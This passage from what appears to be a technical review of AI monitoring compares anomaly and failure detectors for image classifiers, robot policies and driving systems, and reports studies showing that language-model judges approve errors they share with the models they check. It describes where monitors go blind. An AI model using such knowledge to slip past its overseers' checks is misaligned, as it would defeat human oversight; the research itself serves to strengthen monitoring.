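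Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on half of the ResNet-50's features combined with half of the small CLIP model's. It was more accurate than a classifier trained on either model's full set of features, so each model had information that the other lacked or held in a less usable form. That is encouraging for external detectors, which are only worth building if the other encoder contains information the policy has lost.

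### Ensembles that differ only by seed

These figures are discouraging for ensembles whose members differ only in random seed. Suppose the ResNet-50 is the guarded model and the alarm goes off when a second model disagrees with it. The reseeded copy gives the right answer on only 17% of the ResNet-50's errors, compared with 47% for ALIGN. With either model, the alarm will catch a somewhat larger share of errors than this, because two models can also disagree when both are wrong.

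ALIGN also causes more false alarms. On about 12% of all images, ALIGN is wrong and the ResNet-50 is right, compared with about 4% for the reseeded copy. A fair comparison of the two ensembles therefore needs the same alarm rate for both, for instance by raising an alarm only when the second model is confident in its different answer.

Adding seeds can't remove a mistake that nearly every training run makes, such as running past the moved coin. An ensemble of CoinRun agents would be more useful if some members had trained on different levels or with a different objective.

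### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models with different developers and architectures seem to be less diverse than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on HuggingFace's. On Helm, pairs of models agreed on an average of 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%.

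They then tested which characteristics were associated with higher agreement. On HuggingFace, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer and 7.6 points higher when they shared a base architecture. After accounting for these characteristics, they found that agreement was still about 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13.5 points higher on Helm if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

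A monitor that checks another model's answers can miss errors that it shares with that model. Kim and colleagues used language models as judges that marked another model's answer correct if it matched their own. When both models were wrong on the Helm benchmark, the judge approved the wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer as the judge.

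Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA that covers all questions, including those that one or both models answer correctly. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the observed agreement comes from the probabilities that the models assign to each option:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x).$$

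Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities, averaged over $n$ questions. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose each model puts 80% of its probability on the correct option on average and there are five options. Then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = 0.8^2 + \frac{0.2^2}{4} = 0.65.$$

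If the models actually agree with probability 0.79, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.4. Unlike error consistency, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. On two sets of difficult questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching architectures might not be enough to increase diversity.

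Nine language models also judged written answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. Across all nine judges, models with errors more like the judge's got higher ratings, even after a correction for accuracy.

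Flawed answer keys may partly explain why similarity rose with accuracy in both studies. If the key to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake. Such questions account for a larger share of the recorded errors of better models. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so models may choose the same one. Both studies are from 2025 and used models that are now old, so the trend may have changed.

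The image and language results are reasonably consistent. In the image experiment, models that differed only in architecture still shared most of their errors, and models trained on different data with a different objective diverged most. Language models from competing companies mostly learn to predict the next piece of text, and their training texts probably overlap heavily, so a second language model from another company is less independent than it appears.

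### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that neural networks with different architectures, objectives and data are converging on a shared representation, which reflects the statistics of the world that produced the data. If they are right, the representations of separately trained encoders will become more similar as the encoders improve.

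They compare two networks by checking which inputs each places close together. Let $N_f(i)$ be the $k$ inputs whose features are nearest to those of input $i$ in network $f$, and $N_g(i)$ the same for network $g$. The similarity is the average overlap:

$$m(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_f(i)\cap N_g(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a varied set of visual tasks were more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images and the language models the images' captions. Better language models were more similar to the vision models.

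"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why separately trained networks come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

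The similarity between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that the models share an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours per input. With roughly a thousand image–caption pairs in the test, chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. The overlap is therefore real but small, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether to call it strong.

They also expect exceptions. A system built for one narrow task may learn shortcuts that have little to do with a general picture of the world, and they say robotics has not converged the way vision and language have. A CoinRun agent is narrow in this sense, so a general-purpose encoder probably has quite different blind spots. A robot policy that starts from a large pretrained model and learns many tasks would probably be more similar to such an encoder, though it may also have fewer blind spots.

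### Shared neighbours without shared distances

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the evidence for the hypothesis came from the way researchers measured similarity. Several common measures give higher scores to wider networks even when their features are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

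To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images and recomputed the score many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of these shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

When a score was the best match over many layers, they repeated the whole search on each shuffle. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, a standard measure of overall geometry. When it was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

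Two encoders can agree on which training image is closest to a new input but disagree on how far away it is. Because the alarm depends on that distance, anomaly detectors built on the two encoders could raise alarms on different inputs. Gröger and colleagues did not test detectors, so this is only a possibility.

Much of the later dispute concerns how well the representations of vision and language models agree. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement drops when the dataset contains more closely spaced examples, and that it levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that agreement keeps rising for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that no linear map can align the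 two kinds of representation and that scale won't fix this. By contrast, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds that vision and language models largely agree, up to a rotation, even in how their features affect their outputs.

These criticisms give little reason to think a policy and a detector are independent when both read camera images. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that agreement between models of the same kind was far more stable than agreement between vision and language models, and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that it was substantially higher.

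Similar features are still weak evidence of similar errors. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared their ResNet-50 with six other models, CKA poorly predicted which models shared the ResNet-50's errors. Architecture alone can also make features similar. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models had a CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training.

How similar two encoders appear also depends on the test inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and the data it processes, so the model alone probably can't explain the similarity. Two encoders that agree on ordinary photographs might disagree on very strange ones, which are the inputs an anomaly detector is meant to detect.

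### Does similarity on one task predict misses on another?

Most of this evidence comes from comparing two models that do the same job. A policy and an anomaly detector do different jobs, so their errors could be either more or less closely related than those of two classifiers.

Two encoders could share few classification errors on photographs but both represent small objects poorly. If a game policy used one and a detector used the other, both might miss the moved coin, so low error overlap on photographs does not guarantee that the detector will catch what the policy misses. Conversely, a detector that shares the policy's frozen encoder could still catch the failure if only the policy's later layers ignore the coin.

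Classifiers and distance-based detectors also score inputs differently. ALIGN corrects a ResNet-50's mistake by recognizing the object. For a distance-based detector to flag a new input, the input has to lie further from the training data than most normal inputs do, whether or not the object is recognized. Irrelevant features can prevent this even if the encoder has all the necessary information, so the overlap in classification errors can't be used to estimate the joint miss rate.

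A direct test would keep the policy, scoring rule and alarm rate fixed and vary only the encoder. It could use the policy's own backbone first, then the same architecture trained from a new seed, and finally an encoder trained on different data with a different objective. If separate training helps, the joint miss rate should fall with each change of encoder.

### Different encoders, one faulty sensor

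If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same sensor reading, every encoder gives them the same features, so changing the encoder doesn't help. For example, a camera might get stuck and keep sending the same ordinary picture of an empty corridor. Detectors using CLIP or DINOv2 would score every frame as normal, and so would an ensemble of a hundred encoders. A wheel sensor that shows the robot moving would reveal the fault. Other faults, such as water on the lens, make the image look odd, and an ordinary detector may well catch those.

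In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) measured the effect of shared evidence in a simulated power grid. A controller, which can be a language model, sends a request to let solar units feed more power into the grid. A safety gate then predicts whether the voltage will stay within limits. In the usual design, the gate uses the same estimate of the grid's state as the controller.

When an attacker falsified the solar units' data, this gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Without the attack, it would have rejected 99% of them. A gate that asked the same units for their readings again still approved 94%. A gate that also read separate voltage meters and tried out part of the request first approved only 3.1%, but it rejected 22% of safe requests when there was no attack. The requests were deliberately close to the voltage limit, which makes such mistakes more likely.

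The results also depended on how the gate used the separate readings. It approved 58% of the unsafe requests when it checked only whether the readings were consistent with the existing estimate, but about 3% when it used them to recalculate the voltage after the requested change, even without the trial step.

An attacker chooses false data that looks normal, so these figures probably overstate the danger from accidental faults. But Xia also tested accidental errors in the grid's records. In one test, the records listed a solar unit on the wrong phase (one of the three lines that carry the current). The usual gate approved 42% of unsafe requests, and the gate with separate meters approved 12%. The separate meters helped less here because they used the same wrong labels. Two cameras on a robot could also fail together if the software interprets both with the same faulty calibration file.

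## Which detectors give better warning of failures in robots and self-driving cars?

*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025), a study of robot arms, comes close to the direct test of separate encoders because it changes the encoder while keeping the policy and the scoring rule fixed. Its policies were trained by imitation, learning to copy an expert's actions from a set of demonstrations. Small errors tend to grow in such policies. If the gripper drifts a centimetre from where the expert would have held it, the camera shows a scene that no demonstration contains, and the policy's next action is likely to be worse.

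Their system detects this drift and tries to correct it. It stores the features of every demonstration image and computes a new image's anomaly score as the squared distance to its nearest stored neighbour. When the score exceeds a threshold, a second network, the dynamics model, predicts the features that the robot's planned actions will lead to. The system then adjusts the plan to bring these features closer to those of the demonstrations.

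The standard version does all of this in the policy's own feature space. Sun and Song also built one version that uses DINOv2 and another that uses the encoder of an autoencoder. They compared the three on two simulated tasks. In Square, an arm places a square nut on a rod, and in Transport, two arms pass a hammer from a container to a bin. The figures are the share of episodes that succeeded.

| Encoder used for detection and correction | Square | Transport |
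|---|---|---|
| None (policy acts alone) | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Policy's own encoder | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Autoencoder | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The policy's own encoder gave the largest improvement, but DINOv2 gave more than half as much on both tasks. Sun and Song suggest that DINOv2 fell behind because it represents many details that don't matter for the task. But the gap could easily be chance. Each figure averages three saved versions of the policy over 50 starting positions, so DINOv2 trailed by about six episodes in 150 on Square and nine on Transport.

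The autoencoder's result is clearer. On Square, the robot did worse with it than with no correction. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole image, so its features may describe the table and background in more detail than the position of the nut. Moving the robot towards such features can make the image look more like a demonstration without bringing the nut closer to the rod.

These results are about recovery, and detection is only one part of it. The encoder affects when the system intervenes, how well the dynamics model predicts, and which corrections it favours. DINOv2 describes each image with 256 vectors of 384 numbers, almost 100,000 numbers, which may be hard to predict from a small set of robot episodes. A detector that reads DINOv2 features could therefore time its alarms better than one that reads the policy's own features and still lead to fewer successes. Sun and Song report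 success rates for the three encoders, but not alarm rates or missed failures.

False alarms also lower the success rate in this system. In a third task, the robot inserts a hook into a base. When Sun and Song set the threshold too low, the constant corrections could leave the arm stuck at the insertion. In a system that only calls a supervisor, the same alarms would waste the supervisor's time but wouldn't cause failures.

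In their tests on real robots, the policy's own features did register the failures, but these failures, unlike the CoinRun agent's, took the robot into scenes that looked quite different from the demonstrations. In one test, a camera on the robot's wrist started out pointing away from the cup and saucer the robot was supposed to handle. The policy alone kept moving the wrong way until a joint reached its limit. With the correction, the arm tilted the camera down until the objects came into view. In another task, threading a belt around two pulleys, the correction raised the number of successes from 22 to 30 in 40 attempts.

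### A novelty score on the policy's own features

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) also supports using a policy's own features. It describes FIPER, a detector that combines two scores. The first comes from applying random network distillation to the features in which the policy encodes its camera images and joint readings. The second measures how scattered a batch of the policy's output plans is. These plans can differ because the policies are generative and can produce different plans from the same image.

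FIPER measures the scatter of a policy's plans by entropy rather than variance, because a good policy may have two equally good ways to do something. Suppose half the plans take the gripper to the left of an obstacle and half to the right. If FIPER divides the space into cells and each half falls into a single cell, the variance is large but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the plans spread evenly over 16 neighbouring cells, the variance may be smaller, but the entropy is 4 bits. Only the second case suggests that the policy has no clear way to do the task. FIPER raises an alarm when both scores, added up over a recent stretch of time, exceed their thresholds.

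Römer and colleagues trained FIPER and set its thresholds using only successful episodes, 50 for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. The tasks were sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object into place, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. To provoke failures, they changed, for example, the size of the blocks, the shape of the T and the starting position of the chair. They averaged the results over the five tasks.

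| Detector | What it reads | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER's novelty score | Policy's features | 89% | 55% | 0.67 |
| FIPER's entropy score | Policy's plans | 92% | 44% | 0.74 |
| FIPER, both scores required | Features and plans | 92% | 35% | 0.78 |
| Density model (logpZO) | Policy's features | 55% | 16% | 0.69 |
| Distance to nearest cluster | Policy's features | 99% | 76% | 0.61 |
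| Consistency of successive plans (STAC) | Policy's plans | 52% | 17% | 0.68 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. Random alarms always score 0.5 on average, whatever their rate. We can also relate it to the joint miss rate. If $p$ is the policy's failure rate and $A$ the balanced accuracy, the covariance between failure and silence is

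$$\mathrm{Cov}(F,S) = -\,p(1-p)(2A-1).$$

If the policy failed in half of its episodes, the novelty score would have a joint miss rate of 0.055, compared with 0.14 for random alarms raised at the same rate. FIPER as a whole would have a joint miss rate of 0.04, compared with 0.18 for random alarms at its own rate. The policy's own features therefore contain a useful warning, but the novelty score's low miss rate comes with alarms on more than half of the successful episodes.

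Many of those alarms were probably set off by harmless novelty. On the T-pushing task, the novelty score flagged 69% of the successes, and in the failures it caught, the alarm came on average only 2% of the way through the episode. The robot had hardly touched the object by then, so the score was most likely reacting to the unfamiliar scene. The change in the features didn't show whether the policy could cope with that scene, and the score's balanced accuracy was 0.55, close to chance, while the entropy score reached 0.71.

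The table somewhat overstates every detector's performance, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's time window and type of threshold by its results on these same tasks. FIPER requires two alarms, so it can't catch more failures than either alarm alone at the same settings. Yet it caught 92% and its novelty score alone caught only 89%, because the settings were chosen separately for each. The novelty score alone did best when each moment was judged separately, whereas FIPER added up the scores over long windows.

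The choice of threshold also matters a lot. Römer and colleagues aimed for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but FIPER flagged 35% of successful episodes. Their preferred threshold applies to each time step separately, so false alarms accumulate over an episode, and some test episodes came from shifted scenes that the threshold data didn't cover. A more cautious threshold, which has to contain whole episodes instead of single steps, reduced false alarms to 16% but caught only 72% of failures. It also delayed the average alarm from 30% to 47% of the way through the episode.

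Römer and colleagues also tried random network distillation on raw images and state that the policy's features worked significantly better, though they give no figures. They offer a plausible explanation: the policy's encoder has already learned to ignore visual details that don't affect the task, while a network that starts from raw pixels has to learn what is normal from as few as 10 episodes. But a frozen encoder such as DINOv2 doesn't start from raw pixels either, and they didn't compare the policy's features with one, so their results don't show whether a policy's own features work better than an independent encoder's.

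### The same features under different scoring rules

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did the reverse of Sun and Song's experiment, keeping the features fixed and changing the scoring rule. Their framework, FAIL-Detect, covers nine signals, none of which needs examples of failure. Five read only the observation, which combines features from the policy's image encoder with readings from the robot's joints and gripper. Two read only the planned actions, and two read both the observation and the actions.

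The tests covered four simulated tasks, including Square and Transport, first under ordinary conditions and then with a camera that jumped 10 centimetres upwards mid-episode. With two measures of accuracy, this made 16 comparisons for the main policy. The density model logpZO, which learns to turn the features of successful demonstrations into standard random noise and gives a high score to anything that doesn't fit, came first in 10 of them. Random network distillation on observations and actions came first in 4. The distance to the nearest cluster never came first. It reads the same observations as logpZO and used the same kind of threshold, so the difference is due to the scoring rule rather than the features.

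STAC did poorly partly because of its threshold. It adds up the differences between the overlapping parts of successive plans, and its original version uses one fixed threshold for the whole episode. On ordinary Square episodes, that version raised its alarm after 352 steps on average, although a successful robot finished in about 151. Xu and colleagues then kept the policy, features and signal the same but gave STAC a threshold that varies over time, based on how the scores of successful episodes rise and fall. The average alarm came after 119 steps, and accuracy, weighted by how common successes and failures were, doubled from 0.38 to 0.76. On Transport with the moved camera, however, the new threshold lowered weighted accuracy from 0.72 to 0.46.

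The planned false-alarm rate can change the result even when the detector and type of threshold stay the same. When Xu and colleagues raised this rate from 1% to 20% for random network distillation, its weighted accuracy on ordinary Square episodes rose from 0.62 to 0.76. On Toolhang, a difficult assembly task, it fell from 0.52 to 0.43 with the moved camera. These changes are as large as many of the gaps between detectors, so comparing two encoders at a single threshold gives weak evidence of which is better.

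The camera test also shows that a policy can often succeed on novel images. When the camera moved, the policy's success rate on Square fell from 90% to 63%. Every later image in those episodes was shifted, so a perfect detector of moved cameras would have raised an alarm in every episode, and 63% of its alarms would have been false. On Can, where the robot moves a drink can between two bins, the policy still succeeded 84% of the time.

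A threshold can also fail when conditions change. On a real robot, Xu and colleagues tested a towel-folding policy with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula on the table, neither of which appeared in training. With thresholds based on ordinary successes, some detectors flagged every episode. Xu and colleagues think this happened because successes in the unfamiliar conditions were often slow and jerky, so they scored higher than ordinary ones. Thresholds based on successes from the new setting worked better, but nobody can collect those for a change they haven't foreseen.

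Another reported limitation, relevant to what own-feature detectors read, is that the learned signals sometimes depended more on simple readings from the robot, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the camera images. A gripper closed on nothing is strong evidence of a dropped object. But a detector that relies on such readings could miss a robot that neatly picks up the wrong object, which is the closest equivalent in these tasks to running past the coin.

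Xu and colleagues found that the best signal for each task averaged about 75% accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. These signals were chosen after the results were known, so anyone who has to pick one in advance should expect lower accuracy. Still, the alarms often came at moments that made sense to a human observer, such as when a nut slipped from the gripper or both arms dropped a hammer. Failures like these change the scene a lot, so a detector with an independent encoder might well notice them too.

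### Detectors that learn from failures

A detector has a large advantage if it can learn from recorded failures, and it is easy to mistake this for an advantage of the features it reads. Suppose a detector stores feature vectors from successful and failed episodes and computes

$$s = d(e, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e, E_{\text{fail}}),$$

where $e$ is the new feature vector and each $d$ is its distance to one of the two stored sets. A robot in an unfamiliar room might be 6 units from the successes and 10 from the failures, while a robot that has dropped a cup might be 4 from the successes and 1 from the failures. A detector that knows only about successes gives the unfamiliar room the higher score, 6 against 4. With the failures included, the scores are −4 and 3, so the dropped cup now ranks higher. The features haven't changed at all.

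*SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that follow written instructions. The detector is a small network that takes features from the policy's last layer and outputs the likelihood that the current attempt will fail. It learns from successful and failed episodes of several tasks, with one label for each whole episode. The researchers tested it on tasks it had never seen, because nobody can collect failures for every instruction a general-purpose robot might receive.

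The simulated tests covered OpenVLA and versions of π0. The researchers held back three tasks from the detector's training on a benchmark of ten long tasks, and one on a benchmark with four tasks per robot. They also recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 real tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and held back three of those tasks. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed from successful episodes.

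| Detector | Trained on failures? | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE's simpler network | Yes | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | Yes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Density model (logpZO) | Yes | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
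| Variance of ten sampled actions | No | 0.71 | 0.71 | – | – |

The detectors in the first four rows all read the policy's features and had access to the same failures. They performed about equally well on seen tasks in simulation, but on unseen tasks the Mahalanobis distance lost 13 percentage points, the nearest-neighbour score 7 and SAFE's network 3. This is probably because the features encode the task and the scene as well as how the attempt is going. A distance measures all of these together, so a new task can look like a failure. A network trained on failures from several tasks can learn, at least in part, which differences matter. The 4-point gap between SAFE's network and nearest neighbours is uncertain, because the averages come from only three random splits of the tasks and the results varied a lot between splits.

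The variance of sampled actions detected failures almost as well on unseen tasks as on seen ones. It compares the policy's proposed actions with one another rather than with stored features, so it has less to relearn when the task changes. But it needs several samples at every step, which made π0 about 1.5 times slower and a variant called π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. SAFE's network added less than 1% to the running time. We can't tell from SAFE's higher AUROC whether the policy's features give better warning than its actions, because only the detectors that read features were trained on failures.

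Results on the real robot were much weaker. SAFE's network scored 0.87 on seen tasks and only 0.64 on unseen ones, but it was still the best detector tested. The logpZO model, which had led Xu and colleagues' comparison of single-task policies, was hardly better than chance. Unlike the original, this version modelled successes and failures separately and read the policy's internal features. *SAFE* suggests that the real tasks were too diverse for their failures to have much in common.

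This fits their two-dimensional plots of the features. For π0-FAST in simulation, failures from different tasks fell into one region, which they call a "failure zone". But most of these failures were of one kind, in which the arm became unstable and moved into strange positions, often out of the camera's view. On the real robot, where failures were more varied, successes and failures overlapped in the plot. A shared failure zone in simulation is therefore weak evidence that policies have a general internal sign of failure.

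The timing of the alarms raises a similar doubt. In one simulated test, SAFE's network caught 40% of the failures after the very first time step, before the robot could have made a visible mistake. Presumably it had learned which starting scenes or instructions the policy tends to fail on. Such a warning lets a supervisor take over before anything goes wrong. But it depends on training on failures under similar conditions, and it is little evidence that the detector would notice a new kind of mistake.

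Episode length can also make a detector look better than it is. One of the simulated benchmarks stops an episode as soon as the robot succeeds and lets failures run to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would have a perfect AUROC. The researchers therefore cut every episode of a task to the length of the shortest. Römer and colleagues found that detectors that add up their scores over the whole episode recognized failures largely because failed episodes lasted longer. These detectors also raised their alarms late.

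*SAFE* does not test an independent encoder. The obvious comparison would train the same small network on the same labelled episodes, once with the policy's features and once with features from DINOv2 or a similar model. If the second version did as well, the failure labels would explain most of SAFE's success. Many of the failures described here, such as an arm leaving the camera's view or an object slipping from the gripper, are visible in the images, so an independent encoder could in principle detect them.

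### Frozen encoders in driving

Driving provides more direct evidence for external detectors. Keser and colleagues fitted density models to features from four frozen encoders, and these models recognized images from outside the training data better than the existing detectors in their comparison. Most of their tests measured how well the models detect unfamiliar images rather than errors by a car's perception system, but they also found that removing the flagged images improved a separate perception network's performance on the rest.

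This second result is more relevant to joint misses. Let $e$ be the network's overall error rate, $q$ the alarm rate and $e_q$ the error rate on flagged images. The error rate on the remaining images is

$$e_{\text{rest}} = \frac{e - q\,e_q}{1-q},$$

which is lower than $e$ exactly when the flagged images have more errors than average. For example, if the network gets 10% of images wrong and the detector flags 20% of images with an error rate of 25%, the error rate on the rest is 6.25%. The joint miss rate is then 0.05, against 0.08 for random alarms. An external detector can therefore give useful warnings about a model whose features it never reads. The improvement alone doesn't show that a detector reading the perception network's own features would have done worse.

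### Warnings before a simulated crash

In a simulator, researchers can let a car leave the road and count how many of these failures a detector predicted. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tested SelfOracle this way. SelfOracle reads the raw camera frames. They trained autoencoders on frames from normal driving, and the detector raised an alarm when the reconstruction error became too high. It predicted 77% of the failures, up to six seconds in advance.

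Stocco, Nunes and colleagues then built *ThirdEye* (2022), a detector that depends on the driving network itself. It computes attention maps, images that show which parts of a frame most affect the network's steering, and treats unusual maps as a sign of danger. ThirdEye predicted 98% of failures, up to three seconds in advance, and did better than the earlier kind of detector on the same tests. The percentage given above for the earlier detector comes from a different set of tests, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the improvement.

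In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems Using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared the autoencoder and the attention maps with two measures of uncertainty. One measure, dropout, runs the same driving network several times with random units switched off and checks how much the steering varies. The other uses an ensemble of separately trained driving networks. Both measures predicted failures better than the autoencoder and the attention maps. The ensemble did best and caught most failures without a false alarm, even with fairly few members.

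None of these detectors needs recorded failures for training, so failure labels don't explain the ranking. The ranking suggests that signals from driving networks predict failure better than reconstruction error on raw frames. The choice of tests contributed to this result, because the later two studies included deliberately damaged driving networks as well as bad weather and poor light. A damaged network can start to steer badly on a sunny day, while every frame still looks normal to an autoencoder. The frames become unusual only once the car has begun to leave its lane.

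The ensemble's success is also consistent with the earlier finding that networks trained from different seeds share most of their errors. Heavy rain or darkness can make separately trained networks steer in different directions because none of them has learned what to do, whereas the CoinRun agents had all learned the same wrong habit.

The external detector in these simulator studies was an autoencoder trained on the same simulated roads as the driving network, a much weaker source of features than DINOv2 or CLIP. In Sun and Song's robot experiment, the autoencoder also did far worse than either the policy's encoder or DINOv2. Reconstruction may be a poor way to learn which changes matter. If so, we can learn little from these results about detectors that read a good frozen encoder.

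## What does a detector miss when it cannot see the policy's computation?

An external detector that reads only camera frames can't detect damage to the driving network, even with a better encoder. The same holds for any detector whose score $s(x)$ depends only on the input. If engineers replace the policy, the new one fails on different inputs, but the detector flags the same inputs as before.

Suppose one CoinRun agent trains with the coin always at the wall, and another trains with the coin in random places. We fit a detector to screens from the fixed-coin levels and run it alongside both agents on a level with the coin in the middle. If the detector's score responds to the moved coin, it raises an alarm for both agents, although only the first runs past the coin.

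Refitting the detector to the second agent's training levels would remove the false alarm. But refitting doesn't help with two policies that trained on the same data and learned different things. On an input where exactly one of them fails, an alarm is false for one policy and silence is a miss for the other. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the shares of inputs on which the detector is wrong about each policy, then

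$$e_1 + e_2 \ge P(\text{exactly one policy fails}).$$

This share was 8.5% for two copies of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' ImageNet classifier that differed only in seed. A detector that reads only the images must therefore be wrong on at least 4.25% of them, averaged over the two copies. For the original classifier and a transformer, the minimum is about 7%. These minimums are low compared with the error rates of real detectors, so this limit is rarely the main problem for similarly trained policies.

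There is also an argument that an external detector loses nothing in principle. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a fixed network computes its activations (the values inside it, including its features) from the input. Let $O$ be everything visible to the network, $A$ its activations and $Y$ whether it fails. Then

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0,$$

which means that for someone who already has the whole input, the activations add no information about failure. An ideal detector that read the input and had learned exactly where this policy fails would do at least as well as one that read the activations. But it would need a large record of the policy's failures to learn this, or enough computing power to imitate the policy. An ordinary anomaly detector has neither, and the activations give it the results of a computation that it would otherwise have to reproduce.

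A detector that cannot see the policy's computation makes two kinds of error. It raises false alarms on benign novelty, such as a new background texture that the policy ignores, and it misses inputs that look familiar but that the policy processes in an unusual way. Guérin and colleagues came across a simple example of such inputs. Their classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Although these images were as familiar as an input can be, their features often lay well outside the compact clusters of their classes in a two-dimensional plot. A detector that read those features could have flagged them.

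The plot might have been misleading, so they also tested the idea by removing the misclassified images from the reference data of a monitor that reads the classifier's features. On average, the share of errors the monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. The gain was small but consistent across their tests.

### Judging monitors by errors instead of novelty

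Guérin and colleagues also worked out what a perfect novelty detector would achieve. They paired each of two classifiers with their 27 sets of shifted images, giving 54 test scenarios. The shifts were new classes, altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. Since they knew which images were shifted, they could simulate a detector that flags exactly those.

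Even when the shifted images came from new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in over half of the scenarios. The errors it missed were on ordinary test images. With altered or attacked images, it missed a larger share and also flagged many images that the classifier got right. A better encoder would not solve this, because the simulated detector already separates shifted images from ordinary ones perfectly.

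They then compared six real monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, first on detecting shifted images and then on detecting errors, and the rankings differed. The clearest case was Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and raises an alarm when a new feature vector falls outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at detecting shifted images.

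All six monitors read the classifier's own features or outputs, so the experiment can't show whether external detectors do worse. It does show that a ranking by novelty is poor evidence about errors, because the two classifiers had the same novelty labels but made different mistakes.

The comparison gave five of the six monitors the threshold that worked best on the test data, which nobody knows when a monitor is in use. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, needs no threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) chose thresholds on separate data by the same criterion, the F1 score, which balances the share of errors caught against the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold was so low that the monitor rejected every image.

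### Checking for the features a landing system relies on

A monitor can also check whether the features that normally support the output are present. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for a network that finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image, from which software can calculate the aircraft's position. European aviation guidance calls for monitoring a network's input, output and internal representation of the situation. Valentin and colleagues argue that established methods existed only for the first two.

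The network is a vision transformer that started from DINOv2. It divides the image into 256 patches and computes a vector $z_p$ of 384 numbers for each patch $p$. For each corner $k$, a small final stage weights the patches and averages the positions $c_p$ of their centres:

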